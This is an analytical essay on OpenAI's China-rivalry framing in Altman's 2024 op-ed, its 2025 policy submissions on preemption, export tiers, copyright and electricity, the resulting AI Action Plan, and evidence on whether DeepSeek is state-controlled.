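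Altman's call for clarity on export controls left open whether they should be tighter or looser. GZERO Media understood him to be urging additional controls, but a company that hopes to sell abroad might well prefer looser ones. The wording could appeal both to readers who feared China and to foreign governments that wanted chips.

Finally, Altman wanted new ways for the world to set norms for developing and using AI. He recalled his earlier idea of a body like the IAEA and offered another model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The US government established ICANN in 1998 to coordinate the names and addresses that let computers find each other online. Unlike the IAEA, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, ICANN keeps a technical system consistent and does not inspect laboratories. OpenAI would have little to fear from a body like ICANN and could benefit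 from one, since it might spare the company from following different technical rules in each country.

Altman also wrote here that setting global norms would require the United States to engage with China and keep up a dialogue. China belongs to the IAEA, so a body built on that model could include it. Altman placed China on the authoritarian side of his divide, but he did not explain how the United States should combine talking to China with trying to beat it, or what the United States should offer Beijing in return for accepting rules.

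### The wording in Beijing and in the Post

When Altman spoke to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence thirteen months before the op-ed, he wanted China to play a key role in shaping safety guidelines, according to a Bloomberg story that Caixin Global carried. In the op-ed, he cited China's ambitions as evidence that the United States might lose its lead.

In the Post, Altman kept the IAEA comparison and the call for common global norms from his Beijing remarks, but dropped his praise for Chinese researchers and his argument that alignment was too hard for any one country to solve alone. BNN Bloomberg (2023) had reported the Beijing remarks in a story about the "deepening tech rivalry" between the US and China, so the rivalry was already familiar when he chose not to dwell on it there. In 2024 he added the American lead, the threat of foreign cyberweapons and the appeal to "our values".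 The main danger he described also shifted from the possibility that powerful AI might be unsafe whoever built it to the possibility that the wrong government might control it.

This comparison exaggerates how far Altman's views had moved, because the two audiences were so different. At Brookings in May 2024, he already wanted a US-led coalition, though he was also hopeful about agreeing with China on the most serious risks. In the op-ed, he reduced that hope to a point about dialogue in the last of four proposals.

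The meaning of "democratic" also changed. In 2023 OpenAI had used the word for a method by which people anywhere might decide how AI should behave. Altman now wrote that "democratic AI has a lead over authoritarian AI" because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics. In this sense, a model is democratic because of the country its makers work in, even if a handful of executives decide everything about it. Google's models qualify as easily as OpenAI's, although OpenAI was founded to beat Google.

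Altman also used "democratic" to describe an outcome in which AI's benefits spread widely. His argument is strongest if AI from democratic countries reaches more people and serves them better. That may be likely, but basing a company in a democracy does not guarantee it.

*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, similarly objected that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever asked the public whether it wanted chatbots. This is slightly exaggerated, since OpenAI gave grants for experiments in public input in 2023, but ChatGPT was already on sale by then.

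### Is there really no third option?

Altman's op-ed describes two futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use it to expand their power. These two futures leave out other possibilities, such as an American company building AGI and keeping most of the benefits for itself.

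This was the outcome that OpenAI's founders had feared most. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever worried that Hassabis or Musk, who both worked for companies in democracies, might become a dictator. A company that alone controlled AGI could obey every American law and still have more power than anyone could check. Altman might have meant the word "movements" to cover private groups that seize power. But his proposals would give American AI companies more computing power and better protection for their secrets, which would, if anything, make this outcome more likely.

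The choice between democratic and authoritarian control also leaves out an AI that nobody controls. If a company loses control of a superintelligent system, it matters little whether the company is in California or Beijing. Joint control by several governments is missing too, although Altman suggested a version of it in May 2023.

Altman could reply that a company in a democracy answers to courts and voters, unlike an authoritarian government. There is good evidence for this. Musk's lawsuit forced the release of emails and journal entries that OpenAI's leaders had meant to keep private. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market on security grounds in June 2026. Brockman told Forlini that OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before it released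 GPT-5.6 Sol that month. Nobody can vote out the Chinese Communist Party or sue it into publishing its leaders' emails. If the only choice were between an American company and the Chinese state, this would be a strong reason to prefer the company.

The defence is weaker as an answer to the founders, who were thinking about a company that already had AGI. Courts are slow, and the jury in Musk's case decided only that he had sued too late. Elections restrain a company only if the winners pass laws or enforce them, and companies try to influence both. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quoted Altman's 2026 blog post, where he wrote that "we have to work within the democratic process", even if it was messy and slow. The article called this a good instinct but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, to set safety standards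 for leading AI companies. Forlini reported that Brockman had given $26 million to a group that supports President Trump.

Lobbying and donations are legal, and other industries use them. But a company with AGI would have far more to offer a government than campaign money. Officials might come to depend on it for defence and economic growth, and would then find the company hard to punish.

American courts and elections also do little for people in other countries, although Altman was proposing "a global AI". A user in Kenya, for example, cannot vote for the senators who oversee OpenAI. The defence also relies on the US government remaining accountable. Ma recalled that after the former head of the National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board, Edward Snowden, who had exposed the agency's mass surveillance, told people never to trust the company. Snowden's warning was about the appointment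 and came before the op-ed, but the surveillance he exposed shows that democracies also spy on people.

By 2026 Altman was worrying publicly about concentrated power inside the United States. He told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" and criticised those who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". TechRadar took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios reported that Altman told the White House that the government, not any one company, should control the tools for slowing AI development and decide on their use. This policy applies the argument that courts and elections can check power in a democracy. It also implies that a private company in a democracy can be dangerous, a possibility he left out in 2024 when he presented the choice as one between democratic and authoritarian AI.

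### Responses in 2024

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, replied the day the op-ed appeared with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety part "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. He said Altman asked for "investments that will benefit his business" and made vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future, but did not ask for any immediate regulation.

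That is a fair description of the proposals. The security measures would protect a model from theft, but a secure model can still be dangerous. The proposed international body had no powers or starting date. Green-Lowe's group existed to campaign for binding rules, so it would probably have criticised anything less, but Altman himself had called for more fourteen months earlier, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

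A month later the group sent a mobile billboard to the Democratic National Convention reading "Sam Altman is not Uncle Sam". The Center for AI Policy's *Democratizing AI Governance* (2024) called Altman a symbol of unhealthy concentration of power in the industry and said he was filling a vacuum left by Congress. The founders' worries were now being directed at OpenAI. They also expose a weakness in the defence based on courts and elections, because voters cannot control a company through laws that Congress has not passed.

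In October the Center for AI Policy went further. Its *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) said that Altman had called for safety rules in 2023 and then, after OpenAI tripled its spending on lobbying, asked for public subsidies for chip factories and data centres. This change is well documented. The group also claimed that Altman had only pretended to care about existential risk until he had Musk's money. But in 2023, five years after Musk left OpenAI, Altman proposed international inspections of AI laboratories, which counts against this claim.

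Other readers found the pitch familiar. Scott Bade of the political risk firm Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion". He said every emerging technology industry tells Washington that American power depends on it and that the government should therefore subsidise it. In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, the journalist Robert Wright (2025) made the same point about China in particular, calling warnings about it "a smart lobbying tactic" for winning subsidies and holding off regulation. Mitchell noticed that Altman asked for more power plants without mentioning how AI's huge demand for electricity would affect the climate.

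GZERO Media also wondered whether the election explained the timing. Kamala Harris had just replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, and the race with Donald Trump had become much closer. Altman might therefore have wanted to make his case to both sides instead of waiting for a Republican government that would leave AI companies alone. But Biden withdrew only four days before the op-ed appeared, which left little time to plan it in response. Altman's remarks to Axios fit the simpler idea that he wanted to appeal to both parties. He said that OpenAI would work with whoever won and that AI mattered to the country more than to either party. Rivalry with China was a convenient theme for this purpose because both parties worried about it.

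### The restatement of July 2026

Two years later, Altman still presented the choice in nearly the same terms. The Next Web called this his "preferred way of framing the contest" and reported that he had also used it in his appearances before Congress. The article contrasted him with Amodei, whose company wanted tighter chip export controls.

Amodei set out his position in a blog post on 27 July 2026, the day that article appeared. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3. Forlini reported that Amodei opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. Amodei was more concerned with limiting chip exports to China, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models and testing all powerful models, open or closed, for safety.

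Anthropic's position on chips follows more naturally from Altman's premises than his own does. If an authoritarian lead would be disastrous and there is no third option, the United States has an obvious reason to deny China the hardware it needs to catch up. Altman asked only for clarity about export controls in 2024, and he has since criticised them. He could reasonably argue that controls do not work for long, or that the United States will do better by selling its AI to the world before China does. Accepting that democratic and authoritarian AI are in a contest therefore does not settle what to do about chips.

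The two companies also disagreed about open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not. Its signatories argued that open models improve safety and cybersecurity. Amodei thought giving everyone powerful AI was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Brockman avoided directly opposing a ban on the Chinese models, but told reporters that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini doubted that any of the companies was being entirely sincere. She suggested OpenAI feared that a government able to decide which models companies may offer could also hold up OpenAI's own releases.

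Whatever Brockman's motives, his answer was hard to reconcile with the op-ed's categories. Altman had defined the democratic future partly by who built the AI and partly by whether people everywhere could use it. Kimi K3 came from a company in an authoritarian country, but anyone could download it for free, while OpenAI, based in a democracy, did not release the weights of its best models.

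## OpenAI's 2025 submissions to the White House

In the months after Altman's op-ed, OpenAI used its theme in requests to the government and put more emphasis on China. On 24 October 2024, the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI published its own position the same day. OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development", guided by values such as fairness and respect for human rights. It also wanted "oversight, clear usage guidelines, and ethical standards" for AI, especially where governments used it. The statement does not mention China.

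*AI in America*, the Economic Blueprint OpenAI published on 13 January 2025, called AI a race "America can and must win". It estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and warned that money the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China. The warning allowed for only two destinations, much as Altman had allowed for only two futures, although investors could also choose Europe, the Gulf or industries other than AI.

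The Blueprint came out a week before Donald Trump returned to office. In *Star-Spangled AI*, Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to its constant use of the word "freedom" and wrote that the language "seems designed to curry favor with the incoming Administration". The change from human rights and oversight in October to freedom and free markets in January fits that reading, although the two documents also had different subjects. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the Blueprint, so R1 cannot explain why OpenAI was now naming the Chinese Communist Party.

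### Three principles of democratic AI

The Trump administration then invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and on 13 March Lehane sent OpenAI's 15-page reply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He wrote that people must have the freedom to benefit from AGI, protected from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". In its public summary that day, OpenAI replaced "AGI" in this sentence with "AI as it advances".

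Lehane took his definition of democratic AI from the Blueprint. It has three principles:

- a free market with free and fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct "our tools as they see fit", as long as they follow common-sense safety standards and answer for it when they don't;
- no government use of AI to amass power and control citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

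This list omits elections and courts. The first principle does not distinguish democracies from other countries, because free markets can exist under a dictatorship, as they did in Pinochet's Chile. The second includes accountability for the people who use OpenAI's tools, but not for OpenAI. The company had explained in the Blueprint that developers and users "are the ones behind the wheel".

The third principle restrains only governments. OpenAI's founders had feared that a company or one person might control AGI, and the only safeguard against that here is the promise of fair competition, which might count against a monopoly. The public has no say in what AI companies do, although two years earlier OpenAI had paid for experiments in giving it a say.

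Lehane was writing for officials who had to choose policies, so it would be unfair to expect a full theory of democracy. His third principle also addresses a large part of what people fear from authoritarian AI, which is that a government will use it to control its citizens. But OpenAI had listed human rights and oversight among its values only five months earlier, and it brought accountability back later. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) called for uses of AI that "reinforce democratic accountability". In the accompanying principles, OpenAI acknowledged that it "is not elected" and offered to help the institutions that scrutinise how public agencies use AI.

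### State laws

After the principles, Lehane listed four strategic advantages China had. Its government could marshal resources quickly, and it could use the Belt and Road programme of foreign loans and construction to spread Chinese AI. The other two were laws outside China that OpenAI wanted relief from: AI bills in American states and, in democracies, copyright rules that did not clearly protect AI training.

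OpenAI proposed that AI companies could volunteer to share information about their models with the federal government and test them at secure federal sites. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Lehane gave SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as an example of such a rule, and noted that preemption would need an act of Congress. Unless Congress also wrote its own rules, a company that joined would have exchanged binding state law for a voluntary programme.

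Lehane cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, gave a slightly lower count and agreed that the industry had reason to fear a patchwork of state laws. But his examples of overlapping bills, in Texas and California, concerned discrimination by AI. Preempting state rules on model security would not affect those bills, so Lehane was citing a much bigger problem than OpenAI's proposal would solve.

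OpenAI argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is true, particularly for open-weight models. California can fine OpenAI, but it can do little about a model that anyone can download from a laboratory in Hangzhou. Still, the difference helps China only if state laws slow American research significantly, and Lehane did not estimate the delay.

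OpenAI could have argued for federal preemption of state laws without invoking China. According to Just Security's roundup of submissions, the Business Roundtable, which represents American chief executives, also asked for preemption, but it based its argument on companies' experience with conflicting state privacy laws.

Competition from China makes the request more urgent in a way that competition from Google could not. A law that binds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic slows all three and need not change which is ahead. It puts them at a competitive disadvantage only if an important competitor is not bound by it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who argued that the actual race to AGI was between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". If the critic is right, regulating all of them equally does little strategic harm.

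*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quoted OpenAI's warning about the Communist Party as an example of companies using national security to argue against regulation. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepted that AI raises real security problems but denied that deregulation would solve them. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so he thought it made no sense to give up lasting safety rules for a lead that would soon disappear. One could reply, as Aschenbrenner argued, that a few months might be decisive if AI starts improving itself. Lehane instead presented DeepSeek as proof that the American lead was narrowing, which supports Abiri's point that leads disappear quickly.

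### Three tiers of countries

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited how much computing power other countries could buy from the United States. It was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Meyer reported that only 18 close allies could import advanced American chips freely, and that friendly countries such as Poland and Israel faced caps.

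OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers but move many more countries into the top one:

| Tier | Countries, under OpenAI's proposal | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Allies and others that commit to democratic AI principles and are unlikely to let chips leak | No national caps on computing power; security rules for data centres |
| II | Countries that have failed to stop chips or American technology reaching Tier III | Stricter controls, with a path to Tier I |
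| III | China and a few countries aligned with it | No access to American AI systems or advanced chips |

To join Tier I, a country would promise to use AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", but it would not have to hold elections. Monarchies could therefore qualify, which matters for OpenAI's later deals in the Gulf.

Here at least part of the request requires the comparison with the PRC. Export controls exist to keep technology from particular countries, so defending them requires naming the countries and the danger. As an example of the danger, Lehane predicted that China would spread DeepSeek as it had spread equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, by coercing countries that needed AI tools and money for infrastructure.

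The case for selling to more countries depends much less on China. Lehane called the world outside the PRC and its few allies the "Total Addressable Market", a business term for everyone who might buy a product. Nvidia, which makes the chips, and OpenAI, which sells services that run on them, would both have gained from larger sales to Poland whatever Beijing did. Anthropic's submission had a different emphasis and, according to The Decoder, urged immediate action on a gap in the rules that let Nvidia sell its H20 chip, which was well suited to running reasoning models, to China.

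### What OpenAI wanted to ban

News reports presented one item in this part of the filing as a call to ban DeepSeek. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* specified a ban in "governments, military, and intelligence services". The headline of MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) described a broader ban, but the article's summary said only that OpenAI wanted the government to *consider* a ban.

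The actual proposal is in Lehane's list of conditions that "could" protect American technology in the data centres of Tier I countries. One condition is a ban on Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". Another would require data centres to avoid any relationship with the military and intelligence services of Tier III countries. TechRadar may have combined the two.

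Under this condition, a cloud company in Frankfurt that used American chips might have had to stop offering DeepSeek to customers, though a student in Berlin could still have run it on a laptop. Tier II data centres that wanted advanced chips would have had to meet the same conditions. Because so many large data centres depend on American chips, the rule could have removed DeepSeek from much of the commercial market without banning it from any country.

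The condition's scope depends on how one reads the phrase about privacy. DeepSeek's own app sends data to China, but a copy of R1 running in Frankfurt need not. Read narrowly, the condition would have excluded the app and allowed the copy. Lehane did not say whether he meant it that way, but he also warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, which would be a reason to exclude both.

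Elsewhere he asked for "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips". This request is much wider, since it applies outside data centres that use American technology, but it does not mention models. He also warned against building on DeepSeek in critical infrastructure but did not ask for a ban. The headlines were therefore wrong about what OpenAI had asked Washington to do, though right that it wanted to restrict a competitor.

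### Is it protectionism?

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI was hiding "protectionist policies in democratic garb". Writing for the Internet Governance Project, he called the plan neo-mercantilist, meaning that it used trade to increase state power while the state promoted and protected a favoured company. He wrote that when OpenAI talked about aligning the world with democratic values, it meant "using our product".

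Mueller's best argument is that OpenAI's requests contradict its principles. OpenAI wanted a free market that excluded Chinese companies, and wanted developers to be free to choose their tools unless the tools came from China. It also wanted other countries to follow democratic principles "set out by the US government", which gives those countries' voters little say in them. Mueller rejected the claim that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and accused OpenAI of confusing a model that anyone can download and modify with an app that runs in China. He added that no major breach of American national security attributed to China had relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. That record is weak evidence about a new kind of software that companies may come to rely on for important decisions.

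He overstated the ban by describing it as a demand that Washington ban a competitor and control Americans' access to applications. OpenAI also has a good reply to the wider charge of protectionism. Protectionists normally want less trade, whereas Lehane wanted to lift the caps on computing power and admit more countries to the top tier, which would have made trade in AI freer than under Biden's rule for nearly everyone outside China. Even governments that favour free trade keep some foreign equipment out of sensitive networks.

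This reply is a stronger answer to the charge of "protectionism" than to that of "neo-mercantilism". Mercantilist governments promoted exports and tried to shut rivals out of their export markets. Lehane asked for both, and he listed the global ban on Huawei chips among ways to "expand market share", which suggests that security was not its only purpose.

### "The race for AI is effectively over"

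The American fair use doctrine allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it damages the original's market. Lehane argued that training passes this test because models learn patterns from works and do not replicate them for the public. Publishers led by the New York Times were suing OpenAI over the same question.

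He then argued that applying fair use to AI was "a matter of national security". His reasoning has four steps:

1. More data makes more powerful AI.
2. Chinese developers will have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted works.
3. Without fair use, American companies will not have that access.
4. Therefore, without fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over" and America loses.

The second step is plausible, but Lehane stated it with more certainty as the filing went on. He first wrote that China "likely" has access to all the same data, and six pages later that there is "little doubt" its developers will be able to use whatever data they want. His evidence was that the Chinese state supports important industries, which does not show what Chinese AI companies train on.

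The third step leaves out licences. A company that cannot use a work for free can often pay for it, as OpenAI had already agreed to do with News Corp and other publishers. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, proposed licensing in the same round of comments. An AI company can negotiate with a newspaper group, but not with the millions of people who have each written something on the open web, and a start-up could afford fewer licences than OpenAI. Without fair use, American companies would still have some data, but they would have less of it and pay more for it.

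Even a large loss of data might not decide the race, by a rule that Lehane gave earlier in the filing. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, or *I* = *k* log *R*, where *R* is the resources and *k* is a constant. Halving *R* lowers *I* by *k* log 2, however large *R* was, and doubling *R* again restores it. The resources include computing power as well as data, and the United States had more computing power than China. If computing power can replace data, the United States could make up for losing half the data by spending heavily on computing power.

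OpenAI could fairly object that data and computing are not interchangeable for some kinds of knowledge, since no amount of computing will tell a model what is in a book it has never seen. But then the formula cannot show how much the missing data would matter, and Lehane offered no other estimate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites OpenAI's copyright argument as an appeal to a race with China. It doubts the premise behind all four steps, that such a race has begun.

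A judge deciding whether training is fair use has no obvious reason to consider China. The comparison is useful for persuading officials, who can take a side in court cases or ask Congress to change the law. But the argument is too broad, because if Chinese companies' disregard for American copyright is a reason to relax it, their disregard for any other costly American law would be a reason to relax that too. Lehane could answer that he wanted to preserve an existing doctrine and was not asking for an exemption, but the courts still had to decide whether the doctrine covered AI training.

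The copyright section of the March filing had changed most since January. In the Blueprint, OpenAI had asked that AI be able to learn from publicly available information "just like humans do", and warned that otherwise the same content would benefit "other economies". The Blueprint did not call copyright a matter of national security. In March, Lehane cited DeepSeek's progress and described his copyright proposals as "updates" to the Blueprint and the rest as derived from it. OpenAI had begun naming China before DeepSeek released R1, but the release probably explains why OpenAI brought China into its argument about copyright.

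### Power stations and government contracts

Lehane asked for public money to pay for data centres, through a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and government guarantees. He also wanted a law to speed up the building of power lines, which can take ten years or more, and zones where AI projects would get permits faster, perhaps with a national security waiver from environmental review. He proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act to put data centres' orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers'.

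He repeated the warning that unclaimed investment would go to projects shaped by the CCP, and the $175 billion cited in January had become "hundreds of billions". Faster permits can be justified without this warning, because a ten-year wait for a power line is a problem in any country. But the case for public money depends on it, because taxpayers have little reason to share the risk of a private company's data centres unless the country gets something the market would not provide, such as staying ahead of a hostile state.

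The same section hints at an older rivalry. Lehane wrote that building data centres was hard for "newcomers seeking to compete against established hyperscalers with vast resources". Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The passage shows that OpenAI was willing to ask Washington for help against large American companies, as long as it did not name them. Its complaint was about money, though, not about who should control AGI, and it was not a coded reference to Google alone, since the term also covers Microsoft, which was OpenAI's partner.

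The last request was for federal agencies to buy and use more AI. Lehane wrote that agencies took 12 to 18 months to approve a new cloud service, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He proposed a faster approval route for American companies whose models ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. He also wanted quicker security clearances for AI laboratories and federal money for models trained on classified data.

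Lehane supported this by pointing to China's "ambitious targets" for AI in its administration, security services and military. The comparison is relevant to the military, since armies have to consider what their opponents use, but it adds nothing to the complaint about slow approvals for ordinary office work. China is also an awkward model, because its government's use of AI for security was part of what made its AI authoritarian. Lehane said the United States should set the opposite example, but he proposed no new safeguards on how American agencies could use AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked in its own submission for an independent body to oversee AI in national security and intelligence.

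### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which gave OpenAI some of what it had asked for:

| OpenAI's request | The Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state rules on advanced models | No preemption, but agencies should limit AI funding to states whose rules might make it less effective |
| Exports to many more countries | Packages of American chips, models and software for all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance" |
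| Fair use for AI training | Nothing |
| Faster construction | Exemptions from environmental review, and federal land for data centres |
| More AI in government | Access for all federal employees whose work could benefit from advanced language models |
| Limits on Chinese equipment and models in data centres | No foreign adversaries' technology in the infrastructure behind American AI; tests of Chinese models for censorship and back doors |

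The plan was advisory, as IAPP's *AI in every home* explained, but the executive orders on exports and data-centre permits that Trump signed on the day of its release bound federal agencies. His Commerce Department had already scrapped the diffusion rule in May, so OpenAI was freed from the caps but lost the three-tier system it had proposed to keep. The alliance had no democratic entry requirement, not even the loose one OpenAI had suggested.

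The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a major bill, and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to a statement collected in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*. The administration therefore turned to funding, an approach that the International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House’s AI Action Plan* called "Federal Preemption by Other Means". The administration also accepted states' right to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

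Lehane made his strongest claim about China in support of the copyright request, which the plan left out completely. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called this a "surprising snub" and suggested that Hollywood's lobbyists might have fought the AI industry to a draw. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who sent comments had worried about AI and copyright, which may also have made officials cautious. Trump said in his speech that day that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation. But OpenAI's warning that America would otherwise lose was not enough to get an administration that wanted to beat China to put that position in writing.

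The requests that succeeded are weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because OpenAI was often asking the administration to do what it already wanted to do. Trump had already begun loosening environmental rules. Google, Anthropic and others also asked for more electricity and more use of AI in government, and IAPP found calls for energy and data centres throughout the 755 submissions from organisations.

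### The "electron gap"

OpenAI's next long submission to OSTP, on 27 October 2025, was mostly about electricity. Lehane urged the government to close an "electron gap" with China by setting a national target of 100 gigawatts (GW) of new generating capacity a year. He wrote that China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) had introduced the phrase a month earlier and explained that one gigawatt is roughly enough to power a small American city.

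China is adding capacity much faster than the United States, but the figures do not support everything Lehane concluded from them. If the United States met his target of 100 GW a year and China kept adding 429 GW, the gap would still grow by 329 GW annually, compared with 378 GW in 2024. Lehane also described the American addition as 12%, directly after giving China's share of global growth. The 51 GW added by the United States is about 12% of China's addition, but it is less than 11% of the two countries' combined total, so it cannot be 12% of the world's new capacity. He may instead have meant a share of the growth in electricity generated, which is a different quantity. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind power, which produce electricity only part of the time, and most of that electricity does not go to AI.

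As with permits in March, the case for building did not depend on China. Lehane wrote that data centres already waited more than two years for critical equipment, and he cited OpenAI's estimate that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic growth over three years. He used China as a benchmark for American performance and as a reason for public support. He asked for wider tax credits that would cover AI servers and data centres, and for a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials, partly to reduce dependence on the PRC. He also asked again for preemption, this time for companies that worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

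The language in Lehane's October letter was much milder. It treated the PRC mainly as an industrial competitor that was better at building power stations, whereas OpenAI's March submission to the same office had described it as an authoritarian power that might turn AI models against their users. The letter does not mention DeepSeek or use the phrase "democratic AI", and copyright is not among its four main subjects.

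Lehane also proposed a "Classified Stargate", named after OpenAI's data-centre programme, in which private investors and the government would build secure data centres for military and intelligence work. He wrote that one advantage was that the government could operate "outside of hyperscaler constraints".

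## Whether DeepSeek is state-controlled

OpenAI made its case against DeepSeek in a few sentences of the March 2025 filing. Lehane made five claims there:

- the Chinese state subsidises DeepSeek;
- the Chinese state controls it;
- Chinese law requires it to comply with demands for user data;
- it uses that data to train more capable systems "for the CCP's use";
- the CCP could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm.

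He presented the manipulation as a possibility and everything else as fact. The only outside source he linked to was a Cisco blog post evaluating security risk in DeepSeek's and other reasoning models. Such tests can measure how easily a model gives dangerous answers, but not who controls the company that made it.

OpenAI was warning Washington about a hostile state if DeepSeek is an arm of the Chinese government, but was largely complaining about a business competitor if DeepSeek is an ordinary private company.

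### Four degrees of state influence

"State-controlled" usually means either that the state owns enough of a company to decide what it does (*ownership*) or that officials tell the company what to build, whom to hire or when to release a product (*direction*). Two weaker kinds of influence are easy to confuse with control. Under *legal compulsion*, a company runs itself, but the state can order it to do particular things and punish it for refusing. Under *alignment of interest*, a company does what the state wants because it wants the same thing.

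| Degree | What would show it | Evidence about DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | State shareholders with enough votes to decide | No known state stake in March 2025; a small one, mostly without votes, since 2026 |
| Direction | Official orders about research, staff or releases | Official contacts and reported travel limits, but no known order about its models |
| Legal compulsion | Laws that a company cannot realistically resist | Strong, for data held in China and for political content |
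| Alignment of interest | Shared goals, tax breaks, official recognition | Strong |

The Chinese government can legally compel any Chinese technology company to cooperate. Companies outside China also often share their government's interests, and OpenAI aligned itself closely with the Trump administration in the same filing.

### Who owns DeepSeek and who pays for it

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning it trades using mathematical models. Such funds were filling a gap that venture capital had left in Chinese AI, according to Caixin Global's *How China’s Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025).

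In January 2025 DeepSeek had two registered shareholders, Liang with 1% and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en with 99% (Exovera, 2025). *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published by the House Select Committee on China on 16 April, traced the partnership back to Liang and concluded that he "maintains effective control". It put High-Flyer's initial funding at $420 million and noted that DeepSeek shared the fund's supercomputer, which had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The report called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to American security. The committee's investigators had Chinese corporate filings and a strong incentive to report any state shareholder they found, so their account is good evidence that the state did not own DeepSeek when Lehane wrote.

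The claim that DeepSeek is subsidised has more support. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) reported that Zhejiang province listed a High-Flyer company as a "National High-tech Enterprise" in December 2023, which made it eligible for lower taxes and research subsidies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* reported that an earlier High-Flyer company had gained the same status in 2020. Both DeepSeek and High-Flyer also operate in a heavily subsidised technology district in Hangzhou, according to *DeepSeek’s Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025). These sources show that DeepSeek's group had access to state support, but not how much it received or whether the money mattered next to High-Flyer's own funds. Lehane's own filing asked Washington for tax credits, loans and guarantees for AI data centres, so he presumably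 did not think that a subsidy puts a company under state control.

DeepSeek took much more state money in 2026. It raised about 51 billion yuan in June (about 20 billion of it from Liang) and another 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in October. State investors supplied 2% of the June money and 27% of the October money, or about 19% of the total, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The state investors included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life.

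The new investors got few votes. In June, every investor except the national AI fund, which put in just under 1 billion yuan, had to give up voting rights and invest through an entity that Liang managed. Citing company records, 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the October investors also have no votes. Their joint vehicle holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. If each investor's share matches its money, the state investors in that vehicle hold a little under 5% of the company. In August, WireScreen (2026) had traced 81.6% of DeepSeek's Hangzhou company to Liang, a stake that the autumn share issue would have diluted to about two-thirds. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, had already interpreted the June round as securing his control.

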